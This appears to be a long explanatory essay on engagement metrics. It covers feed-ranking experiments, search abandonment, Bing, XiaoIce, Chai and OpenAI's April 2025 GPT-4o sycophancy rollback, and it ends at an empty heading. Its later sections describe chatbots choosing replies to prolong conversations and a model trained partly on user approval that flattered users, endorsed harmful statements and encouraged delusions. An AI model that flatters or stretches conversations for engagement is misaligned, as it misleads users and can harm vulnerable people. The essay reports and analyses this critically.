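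Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user had rated best. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other party and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per person, and a platform with millions might do better. Still, the result suggests that asking people what they want may not fix feeds. On reflection, people may turn down posts that merely grab their attention, but many seem to want hostile posts they agree with.

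A variant that broke ties in favor of tweets without attacks on the other party did better, greatly reducing hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. It worked only because the researchers added a goal of their own to what users had asked for.

A chronological feed isn't clearly better than a ranked one. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram switched some users to chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell over three months by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. But the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram, because the usual ranking had been demoting such posts.

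### Moving hostile posts

Researchers have since rearranged feeds without the platforms' help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that sent each user's X feed to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved flagged posts down in the feeds of some of the 1,256 participants and added more flagged posts to the feeds of others.

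People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale than their control group, while people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Those who saw fewer also reported less anger while scrolling, but not when asked afterward about the whole week.

The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in time spent on X. But The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version later published in *Science*, reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog's account of the same version adds that they responded at slightly higher rates to the posts they did see.

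A longer experiment had more mixed results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer, from September 2024 to February 2025. Some rankings promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Others replaced political posts with ones that both parties might value or that broke political stereotypes. The last added news from credible outlets with varied politics.

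Taken together, the rankings reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They cut daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but raised it by about 19 seconds on X. The increase suggests that X's own ranking wasn't the best possible one for holding attention, since outsiders improved on it with a browser extension. Stray and colleagues reasonably conclude that a less divisive feed needn't always reduce engagement.

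But users rated their experience on the platforms 0.038 standard deviations worse, and their well-being didn't measurably change. Adding news reduced hostility the most (by 0.044) but also lowered experience ratings the most (by 0.068). Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced hostility almost as much (by 0.042) without significantly lowering experience ratings, which makes it the most promising of the five.

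Hostility was one of ten main outcomes, and its fall was significant only at the usual 5 percent level, so alone it is weak evidence. It is more believable because the estimates for all five rankings showed a fall and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size. Like Facebook's own A/B tests, both experiments miss any change in what publishers and politicians post, so changing everyone's feed could have a much larger effect.

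Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that the results of such tests can also depend on whether the algorithm is switched on or off. They switched X's algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed, and off for people who had been using the algorithm. The experiment covered nearly 5,000 Americans for seven weeks in 2023, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching the algorithm on raised engagement and moved opinions to the right, while switching it off had no comparable effect.

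One possible reason is that people follow accounts the algorithm shows them and keep seeing those accounts after it is removed, which Milli and colleagues had warned about. If so, an experiment that removes a ranking algorithm may find no effect even though introducing it had changed people. Meta's 2020 tests of chronological feeds, which had no detectable effect on polarization, would then be weaker evidence that the ranking algorithm had not increased it.

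### Asking users

The platforms themselves have mostly tried surveys. YouTube asks some viewers what they thought of a video and ranks videos partly by how it predicts other viewers would answer. Cunningham and colleagues note that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. In one survey, YouTube therefore made nearly all the options positive, from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding." A survey like this can distinguish videos people were glad they watched from videos they merely finished.

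A survey's wording determines what kind of benefit it measures. Facebook has asked whether a post was worth the reader's time, which concerns only the reader. In 2020 it also asked whether posts were good or bad for the world. People rated posts with very high reach bad for the world more often than usual, and good less often. Facebook meant to use the answers to support models that demoted posts. Former employees have claimed that it chose this question because the answers tracked its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey partly served to justify demotions the company already wanted to make.

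In a 15-day test, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to its "worth your time" survey, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. In another analysis, Facebook used clicks on the X that hides a post to predict which posts people would dislike. Adding this prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 percent and cut viral inflammatory posts by 8 to 10 percent.

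Surveys of general well-being are much less useful for choosing between versions of a product. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically change well-being scores by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its meaningful-interactions change and found no difference in well-being. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent but did not change well-being.

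Small effects need large samples. As a rule of thumb, a test has a good chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations if each group contains about

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people. An effect of 0.05 needs 6,400 answers per group, and an effect of 0.01 needs 160,000. Only the largest companies can collect that many, and even they can't do it for every change. A null result from a smaller survey doesn't show that a change was harmless.

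Companies could instead let people adjust their own feeds, but most platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that only a few percent of users touch such controls. Defaults can have a much larger effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, while 35 percent left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Either figure could be read as what users prefer, and which one the company gets depends on the default it sets.

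### When quality pays for itself

Showing better posts is an easy choice for a company if it also keeps users. Facebook tested whether it does by giving a random group of people a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that penalize things like clickbait and ad-heavy pages. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month, these people were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, activity fell at first and later rose.

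A hypothetical case shows how such a reversal can make a test misleading. Suppose junk makes each remaining user 0.4 percent more active but drives away an extra 0.05 percent of users every month. Total activity stays higher for about eight months and then falls below what it would have been without the junk. The junk would look better in both a two-week launch test and a six-month comparison. The comparison would have to run for most of a year to show the loss.

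Clickbait is a good candidate for this kind of reversal because it disappoints the people who click on it, and they can go elsewhere. The reversal is less likely when users enjoy what harms others, as with attacks on the opposing party, or when being the only one to leave would be worse than staying, as it was for the students on Instagram. In those cases, retention can stay high for years. A rise in long-term retention is therefore decent evidence that a change served the users who stayed, but it does little to rule out collective harm.

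There is little public evidence even for individual benefit. Workshop participants generally believed that many quality measures improve retention, and several platforms had found that predicted survey answers correlated with retention. But Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by those answers improves it. Facebook's result also covers several quality terms together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

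Facebook was less receptive to proposals aimed at collective harm. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a task force called Common Ground, which worked on polarization in 2017 and 2018. The task force warned that its ideas might lower engagement and called some of them "antigrowth." A related proposal, Sparing Sharing, would have reduced the spread of posts favored by hyperactive users. Facebook's engagement metrics gave someone who reacted to 1,500 posts far more influence over what others saw than someone who reacted to 15, and the hyperactive accounts were much more partisan than average.

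Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, and other executives objected that the change could hurt harmless enthusiasts, such as a Girl Scout troop promoting its cookies. Kaplan later said he didn't remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. He also called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic," according to people familiar with his comments. That criticism has some merit, since users in the study by Milli and colleagues did want some of the hostility they were getting. But a formula that gives one person a hundred times as much influence as another isn't a neutral measure of what users want either.

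Zuckerberg approved Sparing Sharing with its weight cut by 80 percent. In September 2018, managers told the news feed team that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value." According to Horwitz and Seetharaman, this meant Facebook wouldn't suppress hostile posts about groups its users disliked unless the posts broke a specific rule.

In their 2024 review, Cunningham and colleagues found that most large platforms still ranked their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. They list changes in impressions, daily users and quality as the typical measures of a team's work. Platforms had added quality to the targets, but a team could still meet those for impressions and daily users by getting people to scroll further and come back more often.

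## What a long session means in search engines and early chatbots

Search engineers learned to distrust long sessions well before today's AI assistants existed, because someone who types five searches in a row has probably not found the answer yet. Builders of social chatbots, which were meant for company and small talk, instead treated a long conversation as their main sign of success. People use an assistant such as ChatGPT both to find answers and for company and small talk, so a session that search engineers would count as a failure could be a success by the chatbot builders' standard.

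### Leaving without a click

Engineers at first took a click on a search result as a sign that the result was useful, and a search without a click, or abandoned query, as a sign of failure. Then search engines began to show answers on the results page itself. A person who searches for tomorrow's weather and reads the forecast at the top of the page has no reason to click. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) used the term "good abandonment" for cases where a searcher leaves without clicking or searching again because the results page met their need.

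The three Google researchers sampled abandoned queries from a week of the company's 2008 logs in the United States, Japan and China. They read each query and counted it as a potential good abandonment if an ideal results page could have answered it. A request for a stock price qualified, but a search for free ringtones didn't, because the searcher presumably wanted to download one. In the United States, 55 percent of abandoned queries on phones and 32 percent of those on computers could have been good abandonments. The lowest share was 19 percent, on computers in Japan.

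These figures are upper bounds, because the logs didn't record what people wanted or whether they got it. The researchers checked the pages Google returned and judged that Google had fully or partly answered about 70 percent of the answerable queries on phones and 56 percent on computers. One person searched for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport, but the page didn't give it. That person left without clicking, just like someone who had found the fare.

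*Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which sixty people did short tasks on a phone, such as looking up a sports score, and rated their satisfaction after each one. They gave 194 of 274 tasks a 4 or 5 out of 5, although 95 percent of their searches got no clicks. The time spent on the results page had no statistically significant correlation with satisfaction, either in this study or in a larger set of real queries for which paid judges estimated the searcher's satisfaction.

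The tasks were meant to be answerable without a click, so the study doesn't show how common good abandonment is, but it does show that time on the page can be nearly useless for detecting it. The researchers did better with a model that combined many signals, such as how far people swiped and how long an answer stayed on the screen. It distinguished good abandonment from bad with 75 percent accuracy.

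### The Bing bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent, and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. People had to search again because their first search had failed, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant by comparison.

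Bing's executives had set long-term goals of increasing its share of all searches and its revenue per search. The bug was a great success when judged by short-term progress toward those goals. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these short-term measurements were a reliable guide, Bing should make its results worse on purpose.

They explain the problem by splitting the number of queries into parts. For a single user over a month,

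$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{user}} = \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}},$$

where a session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. (The full formula also multiplies by the number of users, but an A/B test fixes that number when it divides people into groups.) Some invented figures show how the total can mislead:

| Version of the search engine | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
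|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Worse results, at first | 10 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Worse results, after users take some searches to a rival | 9 | 2.2 | 19.8 |
| Better results | 11 | 1.8 | 19.8 |

When search results get worse, queries per user initially rise by 10 percent, even though each task takes more effort. A short test would end during this rise and favor the worse version. In a longer test, sessions per user would distinguish the two versions, but queries per user would not, because the totals eventually match.

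Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of how Bing judged experiments, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. They wanted queries per session to fall, but only if people still completed their tasks, since someone who gives up also types fewer queries. They also wanted revenue to rise, but only if sessions per user didn't fall.

Sessions per user was a sensible metric for a search engine, since people search often and can easily switch to a rival. But if someone gives up on a search at noon and tries it again at one o'clock, the retry counts as a second session and improves Bing's score. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to tell where one task ended and another began.

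### XiaoIce's conversation turns

Microsoft used a different measure for XiaoIce, a social chatbot it launched in China in 2014. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) explain that developers can judge a task-oriented bot by how often it completes its task, but a companion has no such task. They therefore optimized XiaoIce for conversation turns per session, the average number of exchanges in a conversation. They report that XiaoIce averaged 23, more than other chatbots or human conversations.

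Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could inflate its session length. A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can keep a conversation going, while a useful skill such as booking a ticket tends to shorten it. They expected both effects to reverse over time, because bored users would leave and well-served users would come to trust XiaoIce. They therefore averaged session length over one to six months and also tracked the number of active users.

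The second count was essential because users who quit no longer count toward the average. Suppose half of a chatbot's users have six-turn sessions, half have 40-turn sessions, and everyone visits equally often. The average is 23 turns. If everyone with short sessions quits, the average rises to 40, though the chatbot has lost half its users. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that, for information systems, turns per session is usually treated as a sign of short-term engagement and sessions per user as a sign of long-term engagement. XiaoIce's designers used turns per session to measure long-term engagement.

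XiaoIce's longest conversation in China lasted 7,151 turns and 29 and a half hours. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier paper about the system, claimed that such sessions and the high average "demonstrate the value of XiaoIce to users in their daily lives." Zhou and colleagues were more cautious. They limited sessions to 30 minutes to protect users' health and asked whether a user should remain in control if she was isolating herself by talking only with XiaoIce.

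Zhou and colleagues also reproduce two long conversations as examples of success, and both continue well past a "good night." In one, the user wishes XiaoIce sweet dreams, XiaoIce replies with a tip about controlling dreams, and each sends nearly 20 more messages. In the other, a woman exhausted from waiting for a late train starts by saying good night. XiaoIce answers that it isn't sleepy yet, she admits the same, and they talk about love and loneliness for more than 30 turns. Zhou and colleagues believe the conversation helped her regain her confidence after a breakup. She may well have been glad she stayed up, but the number of turns would have been the same if she had regretted it.

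### Amazon's 20-minute target

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize in 2016, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for users of its Alexa voice assistant. In *Conversational AI*, Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018) describe its grand challenge as conversing "coherently and engagingly" for 20 minutes. They wanted relevant, interesting conversations that "kept users engaged as long as possible."

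None of the chatbots came close to the target in the first year. The median conversation with the three finalists lasted 1 minute 53 seconds, less than a tenth of the target, and only a tenth of conversations lasted longer than about eight minutes. Across all 15 chatbots, trained analysts judged more than a fifth of replies during the semifinals to be incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate.

Conversation length was a reasonable measure of quality for early chatbots. Few people will talk for 20 minutes to a program that produces nonsense every fifth turn, so a longer conversation probably meant the program was making fewer mistakes. This reasoning is much weaker for current models, which can stay coherent for hours. When hardly anyone leaves because the program has stopped making sense, differences in length mostly reflect other things, such as what the user came for and how much the program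 does to prolong the conversation.

Amazon used ratings as well as conversation length. After each conversation, Alexa asked users how they felt about speaking with the chatbot again, on a scale from one to five, and these ratings alone decided two of the three finalists. The finalists' average rose from 2.77 to 3.45 during the competition. According to *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020), the grand challenge required a rating of at least 4 as well as the 20 minutes. A chatbot that only delayed people from leaving would have missed the required rating, although a flattering one might have met both requirements.

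### Chai's experiments on choosing replies

XiaoIce's designers and the Alexa Prize teams used conversation length to judge their systems. Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, also used engagement to choose individual replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. For each user message, a language model wrote four possible replies. A second model, trained on past conversations, scored each reply by how engaging it was likely to be, and the app sent the highest-scoring one.

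The researchers tried several definitions of "engaging." One counted a reply as engaging if the user kept talking after it. Another counted a reply as engaging if the user didn't press the app's retry button, which requests a different reply. Suppose a user writes that she should get some sleep, and "Sleep well" has a 20 percent chance of drawing another message, while "Wait, I have to tell you a secret" has an 80 percent chance. A scoring model trained on continued conversations would give the second reply a higher score. One trained on retries might score the two about equally, because few people would ask to replace either.

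In A/B tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent compared with the same chatbot without a scoring model. The researchers also followed new users for 30 days to compare three scoring models. The table shows the percentage change in each outcome relative to no scoring model:

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
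| The user keeps talking | +23.6 | −8.7 | +12.1 |
| The user doesn't press retry | +3.6 | −7.9 | +24.7 |
| Both | +16.8 | −8.2 | +30.3 |

The model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, while the model trained on retries raised retention twice as much and hardly lengthened conversations. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so combining the two signals may not have been better than using retries alone. But the results are a good reason to doubt that longer conversations are what bring people back.

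The cause of the gain in retention is less clear. All three models reduced the retry rate by about 8 percent, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that the model trained on retries avoided more bad replies. According to the paper's abstract, the 70 percent rise in conversation length "translates to" a gain in retention of more than 30 percent, but conversations were only 16.8 percent longer in the experiment that measured that gain.

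Chai also asked users to rate 5 percent of replies with one to four stars. The ratings contained little information because 84 percent of them were four stars. A model trained to predict four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length. Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot's purpose is to be engaging and entertaining, so they measured how long people talked and whether they returned. Those measures are defensible for entertainment, but the researchers didn't measure whether users were better off. That matters more for a chatbot that plays a friend, given later evidence that companion chatbots can harm some users.

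### A shopping assistant and a sports assistant in 2026

Developers still cite longer sessions and return visits as evidence that an assistant has improved, even when it mostly looks things up. *SkillChain* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant on the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall. A user uploads a photo, and the assistant might find the product, suggest similar styles or identify a plant. It follows written instructions for each kind of request, and the researchers built a system that revises them when the assistant's answers fall short.

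In a one-week A/B test, the latest revision increased the average time people spent on an answer by 2.85 seconds. The share of sessions in which people scrolled to the end of the answer rose by 4.98 percentage points, and the share of users who returned within seven days rose by 1.61 points. The share of people who clicked on a product or asked a follow-up question rose by 1.92 points.

A search engineer might read some of these gains as signs of failure, since people scroll to the end when the answer isn't at the top and ask a follow-up question when the first answer wasn't enough. The return rate is harder to dismiss because the test assigned people at random, but seven days is a short time to support the paper's claim of better "long-term retention." None of the online measures recorded whether shoppers found what they wanted or were happy with what they bought.

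Hu and colleagues also measured quality separately. An AI judge scored answers to 1,000 real queries for qualities such as accuracy and readability, and the average rose from 65.2 to 72.2 out of 100 with the revision. Human raters, who didn't know which system wrote each answer, preferred the revised assistant overall in all five categories of request. But the raters compared it with a version that used instructions written by people, while the A/B test compared it with an earlier automated version. The human ratings therefore don't show whether the change that raised engagement also produced answers that people preferred.

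*Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains for an Alibaba product that answers questions about sports. Between July and October 2026, after an upgrade, the share of users who returned on the seventh day rose to 2.39 times its earlier level, and the share of sessions with at least three questions rose to 1.5 times. The company withheld the underlying percentages, so retention might have risen from 2 to about 5 percent or from 20 to about 48 percent.

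This wasn't a randomized test, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole difference to the upgrade because the two months fell in different phases of the sports calendar. Fans have more to ask about when there are games to watch. The best evidence that the assistant improved is that an AI judge's score for factual correctness on 500 test questions rose from 75.8 to 86.3 out of 100. The average wait for an answer fell from 26.4 seconds to 15.5.

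The team also reports that the average answer grew from about 241 characters to 622, and it treats this length as a sign of "richness." It counts the assistant's fewer searches and database queries per request as efficiency, but it counts more steps by the user as engagement. That could be right if fans enjoy asking about their teams, but some of them presumably just want the score.

One of the paper's examples is an error that engagement data would miss either way. In an evaluation, the assistant answered that the basketball player Kobe Bryant had won 920 regular-season games in his career, and it gave the same number when the team reran the question. The correct number was 836, because the assistant had included games in which he didn't play. A fan who believed this answer would have left satisfied after one question, and the session would have looked like good abandonment in the log. The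 team found the error by checking the answer against other sources.

### A tax question and a language lesson

Bing's engineers and XiaoIce's designers could both be right about session length, because their users wanted different things. If someone needs ten turns to find out when a tax payment is due, the first nine were probably wasted. But a student practicing Portuguese for ten turns would get less practice if the session were cut to two.

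Average session length is weak evidence of how well an assistant handles both tax questions and language lessons. Suppose half its sessions are of each kind, and every session takes ten turns. A better version might settle the tax questions in four turns and keep the language students interested for 16. A worse version might take 16 turns to settle the tax questions and bore the students after four. All three versions average ten turns.

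A company could sort sessions by purpose before counting turns. It has more evidence of purpose than Bing did, because people often tell an assistant what they are trying to do. The wording of later messages also helps show whether they are succeeding. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research in which how people reworded their searches predicted success better than their clicks did. Someone who asks the same tax question three times in different words is probably stuck. Moving on from the deadline to the late fee probably means the person is making progress.

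A user can have more than one purpose. A freelancer who asks about a tax deduction may also want to understand the rule so that she can apply it herself next year, and a long explanation would be worth her time. But a language lesson can run long because the assistant praises every sentence and corrects none. A company that knows the user's purpose can judge whether to hope for a longer or a shorter session, but it still has to find out whether the tax return was right and whether the student learned to use the language.

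## Return rates as a test for releasing AI models, 2023–2026

In early 2023, a few months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used it each hour, day, week and month. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, quotes Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, calling the decision "controversial at the time." OpenAI's researchers were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and some asked why it mattered whether anyone used the product. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. That month OpenAI released a version of its main model that had scored well on this measure, then withdrew it within days.

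### The case for counting returns

In a July podcast from OpenAI (2025), Turley argued that people should spend less time on an assistant as it improves, because it needs fewer exchanges or does the work while they are elsewhere. He said OpenAI therefore didn't optimize for time spent but did care about long-term retention, because someone coming back three months later "clearly means we did something right."

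Bing's engineers had reached a similar view of searches and sessions. Checking whether people return after three months is a much stricter test than checking after a week, but people can still come back out of loneliness or attachment.

ChatGPT's retention curve also has an unusual shape. A retention curve plots the share of people still active over time, among those who started using a product together. Such curves usually fall and then flatten. ChatGPT's curve falls and then rises, or "smiles," according to Lenny's Newsletter, because people leave and then come back months later and use it more. If 1,000 people join in January, and 400 of them are active in April and 500 in October, at least 100 of those active in October must have come back after a gap. BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), an interview with Turley, attributes these returns to people finding new uses for AI.

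A return after months away is better evidence of usefulness than a daily visit, since the person evidently managed without the product. But ChatGPT improved during those months, and more of people's friends and colleagues started using it. Return rates can't show whether people came back because it had helped them before or because they had heard it had improved.

OpenAI's staff also had an early warning that people can return for worse reasons. In 2020 they examined Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's language model. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back "presented risks" and that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

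### Thumbs and side-by-side choices

OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the April 2025 update. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that gets high ratings. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

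In a simple version, the rating would be a weighted sum like the one that ranks a social media feed:

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}},$$

where $r_{\text{main}}$ is the main reward signal, $r_{\text{thumbs}}$ is the predicted approval of users, and $w$ is the weight on approval. Suppose someone shows the model a business plan with a serious flaw in it. These scores are invented:

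| Reply | Main signal | Predicted approval | Rating if $w = 0.2$ | Rating if $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Once $w$ passes 0.375, the flattering reply scores higher overall, even though the main signal still scores the honest reply higher. This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery.

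The April update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was a reasonable addition, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It also said that users' feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

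Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams found that they had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. The post-mortem attributes the problem to a combination of changes, but only as an early assessment. It reports no test that removed only the thumbs data, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown.

OpenAI had been using a second kind of feedback, described in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), which also appears in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two responses and asked which they preferred. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal for GPT-4o, the model most people got by default from May 2024. It called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference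 optimization."

According to people who worked on the model, early versions trained heavily on these signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did much better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same question and pick one. The gap shows that a model can become much more popular without becoming measurably more capable. It doesn't prove flattery, since a clearer or friendlier explanation is a real improvement that a science test wouldn't measure. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

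### HH and the vibe check

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested those versions on some of ChatGPT's users. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check," in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

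OpenAI's managers had to choose between these objections and the numbers. According to the post-mortem, the update also generally did well on the company's prepared tests of behavior, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. Some of the expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model," and later called this "the wrong call."

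The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings. A flattering model would naturally do well on a test that used the same kind of feedback as its training. The usage data were a more independent check, but people may also return to an assistant because it flatters them.

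It isn't clear how much daily return mattered to the decision. The post-mortem mentions usage only as one of the things OpenAI's A/B tests track, and the claim about daily return comes from the four employees. HH led on both preference and return, so OpenAI's managers didn't have to choose between the two measures.

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes more serious cases, in which the new version endorsed harmful statements. Late on Sunday OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

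None of these accounts mentions a fall in return visits. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the podcast that a small fraction of heavy users had flagged the problem and many ordinary users hadn't noticed it. If so, the return rate might have stayed high while HH was available.

### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, and it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would do more to reduce flattery that people tire of than flattery they keep wanting.

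OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost its gains in math, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that through the spring and summer, some people came back to ChatGPT every day for many hours while it encouraged their delusions. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died.

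These cases show that returning to ChatGPT every day can be part of the harm, yet a retention chart would count several of these people among the product's most loyal users. The cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and some would become ill anyway. The company maintains that how much AI contributes is still unsettled.

The averages in an A/B test would hide serious harm to a small share of users. After August 2025, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. If all of them stopped using ChatGPT, the share of all users who returned would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points. If the illness made them visit more often, the return rate would rise.

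OpenAI changed its launch process in response. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence against the model is a matter of judgment. It also began adding tests for sycophancy. These are sensible remedies for what happened with HH, since the testers had noticed something that the metrics didn't show. But the changes don't remove the return rate as a test, and testers who spend a few days with a model can't observe how months of daily use will affect someone.

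### "Useful enough to come back to"

On August 4, 2025, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a general statement of its aims. The company rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success and said that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked." It said it cared more about whether people "leave the product having done what" they came for. It also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

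In the same statement, OpenAI said it still paid attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, because that showed ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to." It said it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, but didn't explain how it would find out whether people had done what they came for.

One of the statement's examples is a person who needs help understanding lab results. That person may not need help again until the next blood test, while someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails has a reason to return the next day. A company could therefore raise its daily return rate by attracting more people with daily needs, without answering anyone's question better.

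Turley thought that OpenAI's business gave it better incentives than social media companies have. He told Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that people use ChatGPT free and subscribe if they like it, so the company has no particular reason to maximize their time. This is a strong argument about time spent, because a subscriber who chats for ten hours a week pays the same as one who chats for one hour but costs more to serve.

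But a subscription business does need people to come back. In August 2025, ChatGPT had about 20 million subscribers and 700 million weekly users, so fewer than 3 percent of its users were paying. Turley saw the rest as potential customers, and they can't become customers if they leave. OpenAI's incentives match its statement closely, in that both make minutes unimportant and returns valuable. This makes the statement more believable, but it is no evidence that people who return are better off. (Turley also declined to rule out advertising, which would make minutes more valuable.)

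The launch of GPT-5 later that week tested the statement. The new model was less flattering than GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT at the same time. Users wrote on Reddit that they had lost their only friend. Turley told Heath that he hadn't wanted to build this kind of thing and that it was "worth taking seriously and studying closely." One user instead told Altman to take such strong bonds "as a measure of success."

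OpenAI soon gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers, although Turley said usage and growth looked great. He warned that "very near-term, metrics-driven decisions" usually ruin a product and that data may not capture how the most committed users feel. Those users had complained about the flattery in April, and many of them complained in August that the warmth was gone. OpenAI's usage figures looked good before both sets of complaints, so they didn't help the company anticipate either.

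### Five percent more daily users

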